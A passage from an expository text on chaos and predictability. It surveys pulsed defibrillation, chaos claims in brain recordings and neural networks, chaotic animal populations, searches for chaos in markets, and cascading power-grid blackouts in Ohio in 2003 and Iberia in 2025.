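Later work applied small, timed stimuli mainly to alternation. Gilmour (1996) presented an algorithm that kept the active time uniform in a model, even at heart rates that would otherwise cause period doubling or chaos. In 2001, Christini and colleagues reported stopping alternation in conduction between the upper and lower chambers in 52 of 54 attempts, in five patients. But controlling a larger area from one electrode is difficult. When Christini's group stimulated one end of a fibre from a dog's heart in 2006, they could suppress alternation along the whole fibre only when the alternation was weak. Fibrillation involves many waves in different places, so a single electrode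 cannot correct them all.

In 2011 Luther and colleagues ended fibrillation with a series of five weak electric pulses, using on average 84% less energy than a single standard shock. A weak electric field excites heart muscle where the tissue is uneven, for instance around blood vessels, so each pulse starts new waves at many points inside the muscle, some of them near the centres of the spirals. Successive pulses gradually brought more of the tissue into step. The tests in living animals were on atrial fibrillation, which is not immediately fatal. In 2021 doctors reported the first human tests of a related multi-pulse treatment, which ended many episodes of atrial fibrillation. Based on simulations, Lilienkamp, Parlitz and Luther proposed in 2022 that lengthening the gaps between successive pulses would work better.

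None of these pulsed treatments requires predicting where the waves will go. DeTal, Kaboudian and Fenton showed in simulations in 2022 that one precisely shaped stimulus could remove spiral waves with little energy, but a doctor would have to know the position of each spiral and stimulate the right places immediately. Such a treatment would be far harder to build than one that works from almost any state of the heart.

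### Chaos claims from brain waves

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records small voltages on the scalp, each the summed activity of many neurons. In 1985 Babloyantz, Salazar and Nicolis reported correlation dimensions of about 4 to 5 in the EEG of sleeping people. A year later Babloyantz and Destexhe reported a dimension of about 2 during an epileptic seizure. These low dimensions suggested that a few equations might describe the activity of a whole brain.

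Better tests removed most of the evidence for chaos. In principle, random noise has no finite dimension, because adding more variables always reveals more disorder. But a short record of noise can appear to have a low dimension if neighbouring measurements are strongly correlated, as they are in an EEG. Two measurements a few milliseconds apart are nearly equal because the voltage has had little time to change, but the calculation counts them as a return to an earlier state. In 1996 Theiler and Rapp re-examined EEG recordings that had seemed low-dimensional and attributed the result to this effect.

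In 1991, Pijn and colleagues compared EEG signals from rats with randomised copies of those signals. Signals from resting or moving rats looked much like the copies, whereas signals during seizures had a clearly lower dimension. Seizures are unusually orderly because huge numbers of neurons fire together.

These tests are evidence against low-dimensional chaos in a normal EEG. They cannot rule out chaos that involves thousands or millions of variables, since no record would be long enough to reveal it. Evidence for that kind of chaos has to come from theory and from experiments on neurons.

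### Balanced networks

A neuron fires a brief electrical pulse when its inputs push its voltage past a threshold. Guevara, Glass and colleagues (1983), in *Chaos in Neurobiology*, showed that models of neurons become chaotic under delayed feedback or rhythmic stimulation, much as chick heart cells do. In experiments, Kaplan, Clay and colleagues (1996), in *Subthreshold Dynamics in Periodically Stimulated Squid Giant Axons*, observed irregular firing in nerve fibres stimulated at moderate frequencies. *Biological Experimental Observations of an Unnoticed Chaos* reports chaotic firing in isolated neural pacemakers as the calcium level around them fell, in a sequence that closely matched a model.

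Neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire irregularly without any such treatment. This is puzzling because each one receives thousands of inputs, whose fluctuations ought to average out. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky offered an explanation in 1996. They considered a network in which each neuron receives about K connections of each kind, excitatory and inhibitory, with strengths proportional to 1/√K. The average input to an excitatory neuron is then

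√K (X + J_E r_E − J_I r_I)

where X is the drive from outside, r_E and r_I are the average firing rates of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and J_E and J_I measure the strength of their connections. When K is large, even a small imbalance in the bracket would make the neurons fire constantly or fall silent. The rates therefore adjust until excitation and inhibition almost cancel, and what remains is mostly fluctuation.

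Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory connections of equal strength, and each has a 5% chance of delivering a spike in any given hundredth of a second. About 50 spikes of each kind arrive in that time. The difference between the two counts averages zero but typically varies by about 10, so a neuron that needs 15 more excitatory than inhibitory spikes to fire does so at irregular moments.

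Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky's network is strongly chaotic even under constant input. If two copies start with one neuron in a different state, their spikes soon have little in common. As in turbulence, the smallest differences grow fastest. But the average excitatory and inhibitory rates are easy to predict, because setting the bracket to zero, along with the matching one for inhibitory neurons, gives two linear equations for them. Both rates therefore rise in proportion to the outside drive.

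Whether such a network is chaotic in the strict sense depends on the model neuron. Monteforte and Wolf found in 2012 that in one common type of balanced network, very small disturbances die away and the Lyapunov exponent is negative. But adding or removing a single spike sent the network onto a completely different path, which makes its spikes as hard to forecast as those of a chaotic network.

### Adding one spike to a living brain

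In 2010, London and colleagues measured the effect of a single extra spike in the cortex of anaesthetised rats. They estimated how much a small input raises a neuron's chance of firing and multiplied that increase by the number of neurons that one cell contacts. They concluded that one extra spike causes about 28 more in the neurons that receive it. If a cell has about 1,500 targets, each has a roughly 2% chance of firing an extra spike. They also made single neurons fire and detected a slight rise in the activity around them.

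If each of those 28 spikes caused 28 more, the disturbance would reach more than 20,000 spikes in three steps. Inhibition keeps overall activity from exploding, but it does not restore the original pattern of spikes. London and colleagues calculated that the amplified disturbances make a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that these fluctuations carry no information. They inferred that the cortex probably encodes information mainly in firing rates rather than exact spike times. Encoding it in exact spike times would require volleys of input strong enough to overpower the noise, and such volleys were very rare in their recordings.

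The figure of 28 may not apply to an alert brain. In 2019 Chettih and Harvey stimulated single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and found that the neighbours' activity fell on average, most strongly in neurons that responded to similar images. Both results show that one neuron can affect many others, but the 2019 result suggests that inhibition largely determines how it does so.

### Neurons that repeat themselves

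Neurons can also fire with very precise timing. In 1995 Mainen and Sejnowski injected currents into neurons in slices of rat cortex. Under a constant current, the spike times drifted apart from one trial to the next. When they repeated a current that fluctuated as natural inputs do, many spikes recurred at the same times to within a millisecond.

This shows that a neuron itself responds reliably, so the irregular firing in a living brain must come largely from its inputs. It doesn't show that the network is reliable, because the experimenters supplied the same input every time. In a chaotic network, each neuron can respond reliably and still fire irregularly because its inputs never repeat.

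External stimuli can make those inputs more repeatable. In 2010, Churchland and colleagues examined 14 sets of recordings from seven cortical areas in monkeys and cats, and found that neural activity became less variable in every set when a stimulus appeared. The same year, Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky found in simulations that a strong enough rhythmic input can suppress a network's chaos entirely. Such suppression could explain the recordings, but so could a network without chaos that a stimulus holds in one of several stable states. If stimuli do weaken chaos in the brain, measurements from idle or anaesthetised animals overstate how unpredictable brain activity is when an animal is watching or doing something.

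### The waking cortex and the edge of chaos

More recent studies place the waking cortex near the boundary between order and chaos. In 2022 Toker and colleagues applied a modified 0–1 test to electrical and magnetic recordings from people and macaques. Slow cortical oscillations appeared to lie close to the boundary during normal waking, further from it under anaesthesia and during seizures, and even closer under psychedelic drugs. Morales, di Santo and Muñoz reported in 2023 that activity in many regions of the mouse brain has the statistics of a network close to instability. In 2024 Maschke and colleagues found that measures of how close people's EEG was to a critical point helped predict how anaesthetics would affect their consciousness.

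These measures may be medically useful even if the theory behind them is wrong, because they can track consciousness without measuring chaos. The evidence for the theory is indirect. Slow oscillations are sums over many neurons, so a result near the boundary doesn't show much about individual spikes, which could be strongly chaotic at the same time. Noise is also a problem, although Toker's method includes steps to reduce it. The mathematics Morales and colleagues used describes a stable network under random input, which can resemble a system at the boundary without being chaotic.

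Destexhe, who had helped make the claims of the 1980s, and Touboul argued in 2021 that there was not enough evidence that the brain is critical. Many studies had relied on power laws in the sizes of bursts of activity, which systems that are not critical can also produce. This objection applies less directly to the 0–1 test. But Kanders, Lorimer and Stoop had shown in 2017 that the kind of critical point that produces such bursts need not coincide with the edge of chaos, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

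### From spikes to choices

Some people infer from chaos in the brain that nobody could reliably predict or manipulate a person's decisions. But unpredictable spikes do not imply unpredictable choices. If the brain uses firing rates, much of the disorder may average out. Its success depends on how independent the neurons are. If each neuron's rate fluctuates with standard deviation σ, and any two have correlation c, the average of N neurons fluctuates by

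σ√[c + (1 − c)/N]

In 1994 Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome measured a correlation of about 0.12 between the noise in pairs of neurons in a visual area of the monkey brain. At that value, averaging across neurons can't reduce the noise below about 35% of a single neuron's, and averaging 10,000 neurons is hardly better than averaging 100. Ecker and colleagues reported in 2010 that correlations in another visual area were close to zero when they controlled the conditions carefully. With a correlation of 0.01, averaging could reduce the noise to 10% of a single neuron's.

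The remaining noise matters most when the options are nearly balanced. Monkeys that judge which way a field of dots is moving answer almost perfectly if most of the dots move together. When the motion is ambiguous, their answers vary, and Britten and colleagues found in 1996 that the random fluctuations of a single neuron predicted the choice slightly better than chance. A forecaster could therefore be confident about the clear cases but could only estimate the odds in the ambiguous ones.

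A few spikes can sometimes influence behaviour. In 2008 Houweling and Brecht trained rats to respond when they felt electrical stimulation in the part of the cortex that senses the whiskers. The rats then responded slightly more often when the experimenters made a single neuron fire a short burst. But the rats had practised detecting this kind of signal, and on most trials the burst made no difference. Nobody has measured how often a stray spike changes an ordinary decision, or how long such a change lasts, so the link between chaotic spikes and behaviour remains unresolved.

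## Animal populations, markets and economies

Fish populations and share prices both fluctuate irregularly, and researchers have records of both but no complete equations for either. Ecologists began to look for chaos in such records in the 1970s, and economists in the 1980s. By the late 1990s, most results had disappointed both groups. Ecologists have since found fairly good evidence of chaos in many populations, especially of small, short-lived species, but economists have not found a secure case. Markets are hard to predict for a reason unrelated to chaos.

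### Flour beetles in milk bottles

The most convincing evidence comes from a laboratory. Flour beetles eat their own young: larvae and adults eat eggs, and adults also eat pupae. If L, P and A are the numbers of larvae, pupae and adults, the numbers two weeks later are approximately

L′ = bA exp(−c₁L − c₂A)

P′ = (1 − m)L

A′ = P exp(−c₃A) + (1 − d)A

where b is the number of larvae each adult would add if nothing ate the eggs, m and d are death rates from other causes, and the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ measure cannibalism. If c₃ is 0.35 and there are ten adults, only about 3% of the pupae survive.

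In 1997 Robert Costantino and colleagues reported an experiment they had designed with this model. They kept 24 cultures in half-pint milk bottles for 80 weeks and counted the beetles every two weeks. In 21 of the cultures they added or removed adults at each count to hold adult mortality at 96% per two-week period and c₃ at one of seven values. The model predicted steady numbers when c₃ was 0, an eight-step cycle at 0.05, chaos at 0.25 and 0.35, and a three-step cycle at 1. The counts clustered around the predicted patterns.

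This experiment, like the one on chick heart cells, tested a series of predicted changes, which noise would be unlikely to imitate. But Rohani and Earn (1997), in *Chaos in a cup of flour*, pointed out that there was no statistical measure to confirm that the beetles had reached the same pattern as the model. They also suggested starting the cultures from several different densities to see whether they all converged on that pattern. Henson, Costantino and colleagues, in *Lattice Effects Observed in Chaotic Dynamics of Experimental Populations*, raised a more basic problem. Because beetles come in whole numbers, a bounded population that follows fixed rules must eventually repeat itself, as a finite network of genes must.

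The three untreated cultures settled at steady numbers. The experiment shows that an animal population can be chaotic, but these beetle populations became chaotic only when the experimenters changed their death rates.

The team later used the chaos to control the beetles' numbers. In 2001 Desharnais and colleagues reported that adding a few adults when the model was especially sensitive kept the population well below its usual peaks, while adding adults at other times did not.

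### Plankton in a tank

Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008), in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, studied a more natural system, a food web from the Baltic Sea. It included bacteria, several kinds of plant plankton, the animals that eat them and predators of those animals. The researchers kept it in a laboratory tank under constant conditions and sampled it twice a week for more than 2,300 days. The numbers of each species rose and fell by factors of hundreds or thousands, and none stabilized.

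The Lyapunov exponents were positive and similar for all the species, at roughly 0.06 per day, which gives a Lyapunov time of about 17 days. The prediction horizon was 15 to 30 days, or about one to two Lyapunov times. That is short, but plankton counts are inaccurate, and at this rate a 20% error would grow to 100% in about 27 days. According to Science 2.0's *Chaos in food webs*, Benincà said that forecasters can at best give the limits within which each species will fluctuate.

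Even a single species may fluctuate chaotically on its own. *Intrinsic nonlinear dynamics drive single-species systems* (2022) reports irregular fluctuations in nearly all of its cultures of single-celled organisms, although only two experiments gave clearly positive Lyapunov exponents. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* (2022) reports signs of chaos in most cultures of two microbes. Part of its evidence is that cultures that began almost alike soon diverged, which is weaker evidence because noise also makes cultures diverge.

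### A survey of 172 field records

For decades ecologists found little chaos in field records. A 2007 survey classified only one of 634 records as chaotic. A 1995 survey with more flexible methods found chaos in about 11% of 27 records. According to Physics Today's *Ecology is more chaotic than previously thought* (2022), when the ecologist Stephan Munch suggested that chaos might be common, a colleague asked whether ecologists had already disproved that in the 1990s.

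Rogers, Johnson and Munch then repeated the search (2022, *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*). They first tested six methods on artificial records from 37 chaotic, regular and random models. These records had about as few counts and as much noise as real ones. They rejected three of the methods because each misclassified more than half of either the chaotic or the non-chaotic records.

| Method | Chaotic records missed | False alarms | Field records classified as chaotic |
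|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 29% | 4% | 34% |
| Recurrence quantification | 37% | 13% | 41% |
| Permutation entropy | 26% | 18% | 51% |
| Direct | 8% | 66% | rejected |
| Horizontal visibility | 62% | 10% | rejected |
| Chaos decision tree | 73% | 2% | rejected |

The direct method, which measures how fast similar stretches of a record diverge, could not distinguish chaos from noise. Rogers and colleagues relied mainly on the Jacobian method, which estimates the exponent from a fitted model, because it produced few false positives and worked best on short records.

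They applied it to 172 field records of 30 to 197 counts each, and classified 58 as chaotic. Six of these had strong trends or nearly linear behaviour and were probably mistakes, which would lower the share from 34% to 30%. But the method also misses chaos. If its error rates on field data match those on the artificial records, the true share is

(0.34 − 0.04)/(0.71 − 0.04)

or about 45%. Nobody knows how closely the artificial records resemble real populations, so this correction is only a rough guide.

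Most earlier surveys had assumed that next year's population depends only on this year's. When Rogers and colleagues made the same assumption in their own method, the share of records classified as chaotic fell from 34% to 9.9%, and with the standard one-variable formulas it fell to 6% or less. In the flour beetles, for example, the number of adults depends on the number of pupae two weeks earlier, so a model that includes only adults treats the effect of the pupae as noise and can miss the chaos.

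Chaos is also harder to detect in short records. When the team cut the 58 chaotic records to their last 30 counts, the method no longer detected chaos in 24 of them. Among records with at least 70 counts, 58% were chaotic.

### Small animals and large ones

Chaos was much more common in small, short-lived species:

| Group | Records | Share chaotic |
|---|---|---|
| Plant plankton | 21 | 81% |
| Animal plankton | 13 | 77% |
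| Insects | 21 | 43% |
| Bony fish | 17 | 29% |
| Birds | 62 | 18% |
| Mammals | 38 | 16% |

The plankton figures are less reliable than they look, because 33 of the 34 plankton records came from one place in the sea. Species that live together affect one another, so these records are not independent, and currents may have carried patches of plankton past the sampling point. As a check, the team analysed 34 records of animal plankton from three lakes and found chaos in 47% of them. When they counted places instead of records, 12 of 57 places (21%) were chaotic.

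Populations of large animals may also be chaotic without the data showing it. In Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Chaos Found to Lurk in Ecosystems* (2022), Munch says that the records of animals such as wolves may be too short. A wolf generation lasts almost five years, so a 50-year record covers only about ten generations, whereas some diatoms (single-celled algae) reproduce every 15 hours.

Among the chaotic populations, errors grew more slowly in heavier species. The Lyapunov exponent λ fell with body mass M roughly as

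λ ∝ M^(−1/6)

so a species a million times heavier has a Lyapunov time about ten times as long. Some of this may come from how ecologists collect the data. They typically count plankton every month and large animals every year, and the same growth of error per count is twelve times slower per month in a yearly record. But populations from controlled laboratory experiments fitted the same line, which suggests that much of the effect is real.

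### Doubts about the field evidence

Dennis and colleagues showed that noise can give even a stable population a positive exponent, and ecologists disagree about whether to call this chaos. *Chaos in Ecology* (Hastings, Hom and colleagues, 1993) uses "chaos" for any system that amplifies disturbances on average, even if it would settle down without noise, whereas Dennis and colleagues reserve the word for systems that would be chaotic without noise. Noise could explain some of the 58 cases but is unlikely to explain most of them, because the Jacobian method had a low rate of false alarms on noisy artificial records.

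The tests also assume that a population follows the same rules throughout the record. The ecologist Aaron King told Quanta Magazine that chaos is "fundamentally a stationary concept", while the climate and many ecosystems are changing. *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos* (2025) acknowledges that its own short experiments have this problem. It also notes that researchers may need 10,000 counts or more to measure an exponent precisely, but far fewer to tell whether it is positive.

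Lindström (2026), in *Ecological systems in a modeling perspective*, asked whether population records can reveal even nonlinearity, without which there can be no chaos. He modelled microbes in a vessel with a steady supply of nutrients, where the population X grows as

dX/dt = RX(1 − X/K)

until it reaches a stable level K. The only noise came from chance births and deaths. While the population stays near K, a linear model fits almost as well, and the usual statistical criteria prefer it because it has fewer constants. The nonlinearity shows only when the record includes enough low counts. Even the classic insect records, with a few hundred counts each, were barely long enough. This matters more for populations that seem stable than for the chaotic ones, because strong fluctuations tend to include low counts.

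### Fisheries and conservation

According to Physics Today, most plans for managing wild populations aim for a stable number of animals. A chaotic population has no stable number, and a fixed yearly catch can be dangerous. If a fish stock varies between 20,000 and 200,000 tonnes, a catch of 15,000 tonnes takes 7.5% of the fish in the best year and 75% in the worst. Setting the catch at a fixed share of the stock estimated in the latest survey is a form of feedback correction that avoids this problem without a long forecast.

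Chaotic systems can also be forecast over the short term, unlike pure noise. In the field records, next-step forecasts were slightly more accurate for the chaotic populations than for the others. *Chaos in ecology is more common than you think*, an account of the 2022 survey, warns that managers who ignore chaos may trust long-term forecasts too much and miss useful short-term ones.

Forecasts of whole groups can be even better. Rogers and colleagues found in *Intermittent instability is widespread in plankton communities* that broad groups of plankton were more stable and predictable than the finer groups within them, and that errors grew fastest in spring, when plankton multiply quickly. A water company forecasting the total amount of algae next week therefore has an easier task than a biologist forecasting which species will dominate in three months.

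### A test for hidden order in prices

Economists usually study returns, the percentage changes in a price from one day or week to the next. Returns have little linear correlation with earlier returns, but this does not rule out chaos, so economists needed a test that could detect other kinds of order.

William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman devised one in 1987 from the correlation integral, which also underlies the correlation dimension that researchers calculated for heartbeats and brain waves. Take every stretch of m successive returns and compare it with every other stretch. The correlation integral C_m(ε) is the share of pairs in which all m matching returns differ by less than ε. If returns are independent of one another, then

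C_m(ε) = C₁(ε)^m

For example, if 30% of single returns lie within ε of each other, 9% of two-day stretches should match. The test statistic is

W = √n [C_m(ε) − C₁(ε)^m]/s

where n is the number of stretches and s is a standard deviation estimated from the data. If the returns are independent and the record is long, W follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 2 or below −2 would be unusual. Economists first remove ordinary correlations by fitting a linear model, and then apply the test to what is left.

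A large value of W shows that the returns are not independent, which can happen without chaos. Suppose that a market alternates between long calm periods and long turbulent ones, and that the direction of every move is random. The returns on two calm days have a 60% chance of matching, and those on any other pair of days have a 20% chance. If half the days are calm, a quarter of the pairs consist of two calm days, so C₁ is 30%. C₂ is ¼ × 0.36 + ¾ × 0.04, or 12%, compared with the 9% expected for independent returns. With enough data the test would detect this difference, although nobody could predict whether the market would rise or fall.

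### The search in markets and economies

Scheinkman and LeBaron reported in 1989 that weekly returns on US shares were not independent. When they shuffled the returns into random order, a simple kind of surrogate data test, the shuffled records looked more disorderly than the real one. This was good evidence of nonlinearity, which they considered compatible with chaos but not proof of it.

In 1991, Hsieh examined the cause of nonlinearity in stock returns. If low-dimensional chaos drove share prices, a forecaster could predict the next return from what followed similar periods in the past. Hsieh tried this, but his forecasts were no better than those that assumed returns were random. He attributed the nonlinearity mainly to changes in volatility, the typical size of price movements, because large movements tend to follow large ones. But the standard models of changing volatility did not explain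 all of it.

The strongest early claim of chaos came in 1988, when Barnett and Chen reported low-dimensional chaos in several measures of the US money supply, based on about 800 weekly values. Ramsey, Sayers and Rothman re-examined this and other economic claims in 1990. They argued that calculations from so few values tend to underestimate the dimension, and they found no convincing evidence of chaos after allowing for this. Other economists repeated Barnett and Chen's calculations and defended the result, so the dispute continued for years.

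Barnett then helped organise a competition to find out why the tests disagreed. The results appeared in 1997. The organiser generated ten artificial records, some short and some long, from five models. One was the logistic map in a chaotic range, and the other four were random processes, some linear and some nonlinear. Experts in five tests, including the one by Brock, Dechert and Scheinkman, analysed the records without knowing which model had produced them.

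The tests often gave different results, partly because they checked for different properties. Some checked for any departure from independence and others for particular kinds of nonlinearity. Only one tested directly for chaos, by fitting a neural network to each record and estimating its Lyapunov exponent. That test is closely related to the Jacobian method that later worked best on animal populations.

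In 2003, Shintani and Linton applied a test of the same family to the economic output of several countries. They could reject a positive exponent in many cases, but warned that short records and noise might have affected the result. The choice of method therefore does not fully explain the contrast between populations and economies.

### More recent claims of chaos

Some economists still report chaos. In 2017 Tsionas and Michaelides analysed daily share returns from the United States and five European countries between 2003 and 2014. They fitted a model in which returns and volatility affect each other, and found a positive Lyapunov exponent both before and after the financial crisis.

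Their result depends heavily on the model. When they used a simpler one without this interaction, the data gave little support for chaos. Volatility also can't be observed directly, so they had to infer half of the system they were testing from the other half. Since the model includes noise, Dennis and colleagues' warning about positive exponents applies here. More accurate forecasts of returns on new data would be much stronger evidence.

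Inglada-Perez reached the opposite conclusion in 2020 after applying twelve techniques, five of them specific to chaos, to about two decades of daily values for four share indices from the United States, Spain and Japan. The results indicated nonlinearity but gave no clear evidence of chaos.

### Traders remove the patterns they find

Prices would be hard to forecast even without chaos. If a share reliably rose by 1% every Monday, traders would buy it on Friday, pushing up Friday's price until the remaining gain no longer covered the cost of trading. The price would then move mostly in response to news that traders did not expect.

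McLean and Pontiff measured this effect in 2016 by studying 97 characteristics of companies that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns. Trading strategies based on these predictors earned 26% less after the original data ended, and 58% less once the papers were published. The first decline suggests that some of the patterns were partly accidental, and much of the further decline probably came from traders who read the papers. The patterns did not disappear completely. Grossman and Stiglitz had argued in 1980 that they cannot, because nobody would pay to look for patterns if there were no profit in finding them.

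This makes low-dimensional chaos in returns unlikely to last. It is predictable for a few steps, so whoever discovered it could make money until their trading removed the pattern. Plankton don't change their own fluctuations in this way. Changes in volatility can last longer, because a trader who knows that tomorrow will be turbulent still doesn't know whether to buy or sell.

People cannot remove a recession from a national economy as directly as traders can remove a pattern in share prices, but they do react to forecasts and policies. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship in past data may therefore break down when a government tries to use it.

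### Players who never settle

Competition can also produce chaos of its own. In 2013 Galla and Farmer simulated two players who repeatedly played a game with many possible moves, typically 50 each, and random payoffs. Each player gradually shifted towards the moves that had done well. If x_i is the probability that the first player chooses move i, y_j the probability that the second chooses move j, and a_ij the first player's payoff, then after each round of learning

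x_i becomes proportional to x_i^(1−α) exp(β Σ_j a_ij y_j)

and the second player learns in the same way. The constant α sets how quickly the players forget, and β how strongly they respond to payoffs.

Players with short memories settled into a single stable pattern of play. Players with long memories settled into one of many stable patterns if a move that was good for one tended to be good for the other. If one player's gain tended to be the other's loss, players with long memories often never settled. They kept adapting to each other, and their play was chaotic, often with so many dimensions that it was effectively random. The players' total payoff changed in bursts separated by quiet periods, much as volatility does in financial markets.

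Sanders, Farmer and Galla found in 2018 that chaos became more common in simulated games as the number of players grew. The simulations show that learning need not lead to a stable outcome, but not how often real competitors behave this way. Most real games have more structure than the simulated ones, whose payoffs were random, and people can reason about an opponent's next move instead of only repeating what has worked. The simulations produce bursts of volatility like those in financial markets, but this is weak evidence that markets work the same way, because many other models produce them too.

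### What the failed searches leave open

Economists' tests would miss the high-dimensional chaos that Galla and Farmer describe. As a rough rule, finding close matches in D dimensions takes 10^D values. A century of daily share prices contains about 25,000 values, enough for four dimensions. Quarterly figures for US output since 1947 give about 300, enough for two. The records of thousands of traders and companies interacting chaotically in dozens of dimensions would look like noise.

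The searches therefore provide evidence against simple chaos in markets and economies, but little evidence for or against complex (high-dimensional) chaos. Knowing whether complex chaos is present would help a forecaster little, because using it to predict prices would require knowing what a large number of traders were about to do. An investor can estimate volatility, spread money across many shares and revise the plan as prices change, whether the fluctuations come from chaos or from unexpected news.

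## Cascading failures in power grids

An electricity grid has operators whose job is to keep it predictable. They nearly always succeed, but occasionally one failure sets off others, and tens of millions of people lose power. Nobody can forecast when this will happen or how far the failures will spread, although past records give a rough idea of how often to expect it.

### How operators keep a grid steady

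A grid stores very little energy, so generators must supply almost exactly as much power as consumers use at every moment. Total demand is fairly easy to forecast because the choices of millions of households mostly average out. Any remaining mismatch changes the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When a power station fails, the spinning rotors of the other generators give up some of their energy and slow down. The frequency f then changes at an initial rate of

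df/dt = f₀ΔP/(2HS)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the surplus of power (negative after a failure) and S the capacity of the running generators. H measures their inertia, as the time for which the energy in their rotors could supply their full output. With 300 gigawatts (GW) of generators and an H of 5 seconds, the loss of a 1 GW station makes the frequency fall by about 0.017 Hz each second.

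Generators with spare capacity detect the fall in frequency and raise their output in proportion to it. This feedback works whichever power station fails. Operators in continental Europe keep 3 GW of this capacity ready, and all of it is in use once the frequency has dropped by 0.2 Hz. Losing 1 GW therefore lowers the frequency by only about 0.07 Hz, and slower controls return it to normal over several minutes. If the frequency falls to about 49 Hz, relays start to disconnect consumers to save the rest of the grid.

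Operators also follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. A computer removes each major line, transformer and generator in turn from a model of the grid and checks that the rest would keep working. After a real failure, operators typically have about half an hour to make the grid secure against the next one.

### How one failure causes the next

Power divides among the available lines according to their electrical properties, so when a line fails, its load moves to the others at once. Suppose that four identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW), together carry 290 MW. If one fails, the other three carry about 97 MW each, and nothing else happens. If the four lines carry 310 MW, about 7% more, the loss of one leaves the others with about 103 MW each. When one of these disconnects, the last two must carry 155 MW each, and soon all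 four are out of service.

An overloaded line may take many minutes to heat up, expand and sag before it fails, which gives operators time to reduce the load. Relays that detect a dangerous current or voltage can act within a fraction of a second.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The largest blackout in North American history cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, interrupting 61,800 MW of demand. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that the blackout could have been prevented.

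The cascade began in northern Ohio, in the network of a company called FirstEnergy. Three of its main lines failed at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, after sagging into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. The lines were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated loads. Their power moved to smaller lines, which began to fail at 15:39. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected another main line, Sammis–Star, because the line's high current and low voltage resembled a short circuit.

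Until then the process had taken an hour. Less than five minutes later, at 16:10:45, the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, and it soon broke into several electrical islands. Most of them lost power because generation and demand did not match.

The early steps were foreseeable. Regular tree trimming would have prevented the first line failures, and a standard calculation after the second would have shown how little margin was left. But a software fault had disabled FirstEnergy's alarms at 14:14, and its operators did not realise they were losing lines. The Task Force estimated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed would have stopped the cascade. That is about 2.4% of the demand eventually lost. In the last few minutes, nobody could have calculated the order of the failures or the borders of the islands in time,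 because both depended on power surges and the settings of hundreds of relays.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout spread through rising voltage instead of overloaded lines. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first of its kind.

Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between parts of the grid without doing useful work. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that a power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces depends on the square of the voltage and stays nearly constant, while the amount it absorbs depends on the square of the current. Halving the current cuts the amount absorbed to a quarter, which leaves more reactive power in the grid and raises the voltage.

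Two oscillations disturbed the grid in the half hour before the blackout. The first began at 12:03 and came from the controls of a renewable power plant. In the second, at 12:19, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds. Operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations stopped, but the voltage rose because the lines now carried less current and fewer reactors were switched on.

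At 12:32 the voltage was still within its limits. It then began to climb, and plants began to disconnect:

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output | about 500 MW |
| | Smaller wind and solar plants disconnect or reduce output | 208 MW |
| | Net demand on local grids rises, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect | about 317 MW |
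| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The last ordinary lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the blackout is complete | |

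Each plant that disconnected raised the voltage, because the lines then carried less current and the plant stopped absorbing reactive power. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. In Portugal, where renewable plants above 1 MW helped control the voltage, none disconnected until the Spanish grid was already collapsing.

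The losses up to 12:33:18 were about as large as Europe's 3 GW reserve could cover, but that reserve corrects frequency, not voltage. Automatic load shedding raised the voltage further because the disconnected consumers had also been absorbing reactive power. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

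Much of this was foreseeable. In the slides *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) stresses that the rise in voltage was to be expected, since raising voltage is one of the standard ways to damp oscillations. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, reports that a power station in Andalusia that could have helped control the voltage was out of service, and that the Spanish operator had decided that morning that no daytime replacement was needed. The operator later called on another plant, which did not connect in time. Only 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had to switch on the rest by hand. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) concludes that the conditions were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable".

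The operators could not have predicted which plants would disconnect, or when. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the main grid beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below the Spanish limit of 435 kilovolts. Investigators found that protection settings at many plants did not match the requirements, and they could not establish why most of the plants in the last group disconnected. The incorrect settings were already present, like the impurities that spoil a chemical synthesis, and inspections could have found them.

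The N−1 rule offered little protection. Digital Substation reports that the grid had passed its N−1 calculations that morning, but such calculations normally assume that plants will stay connected when the rules require them to.

### The sizes of blackouts

In 2004 Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole published an analysis of about 400 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. Large blackouts were far more common than they would be if sizes followed a normal or exponential distribution. The probability of a blackout of size x fell roughly as a power law:

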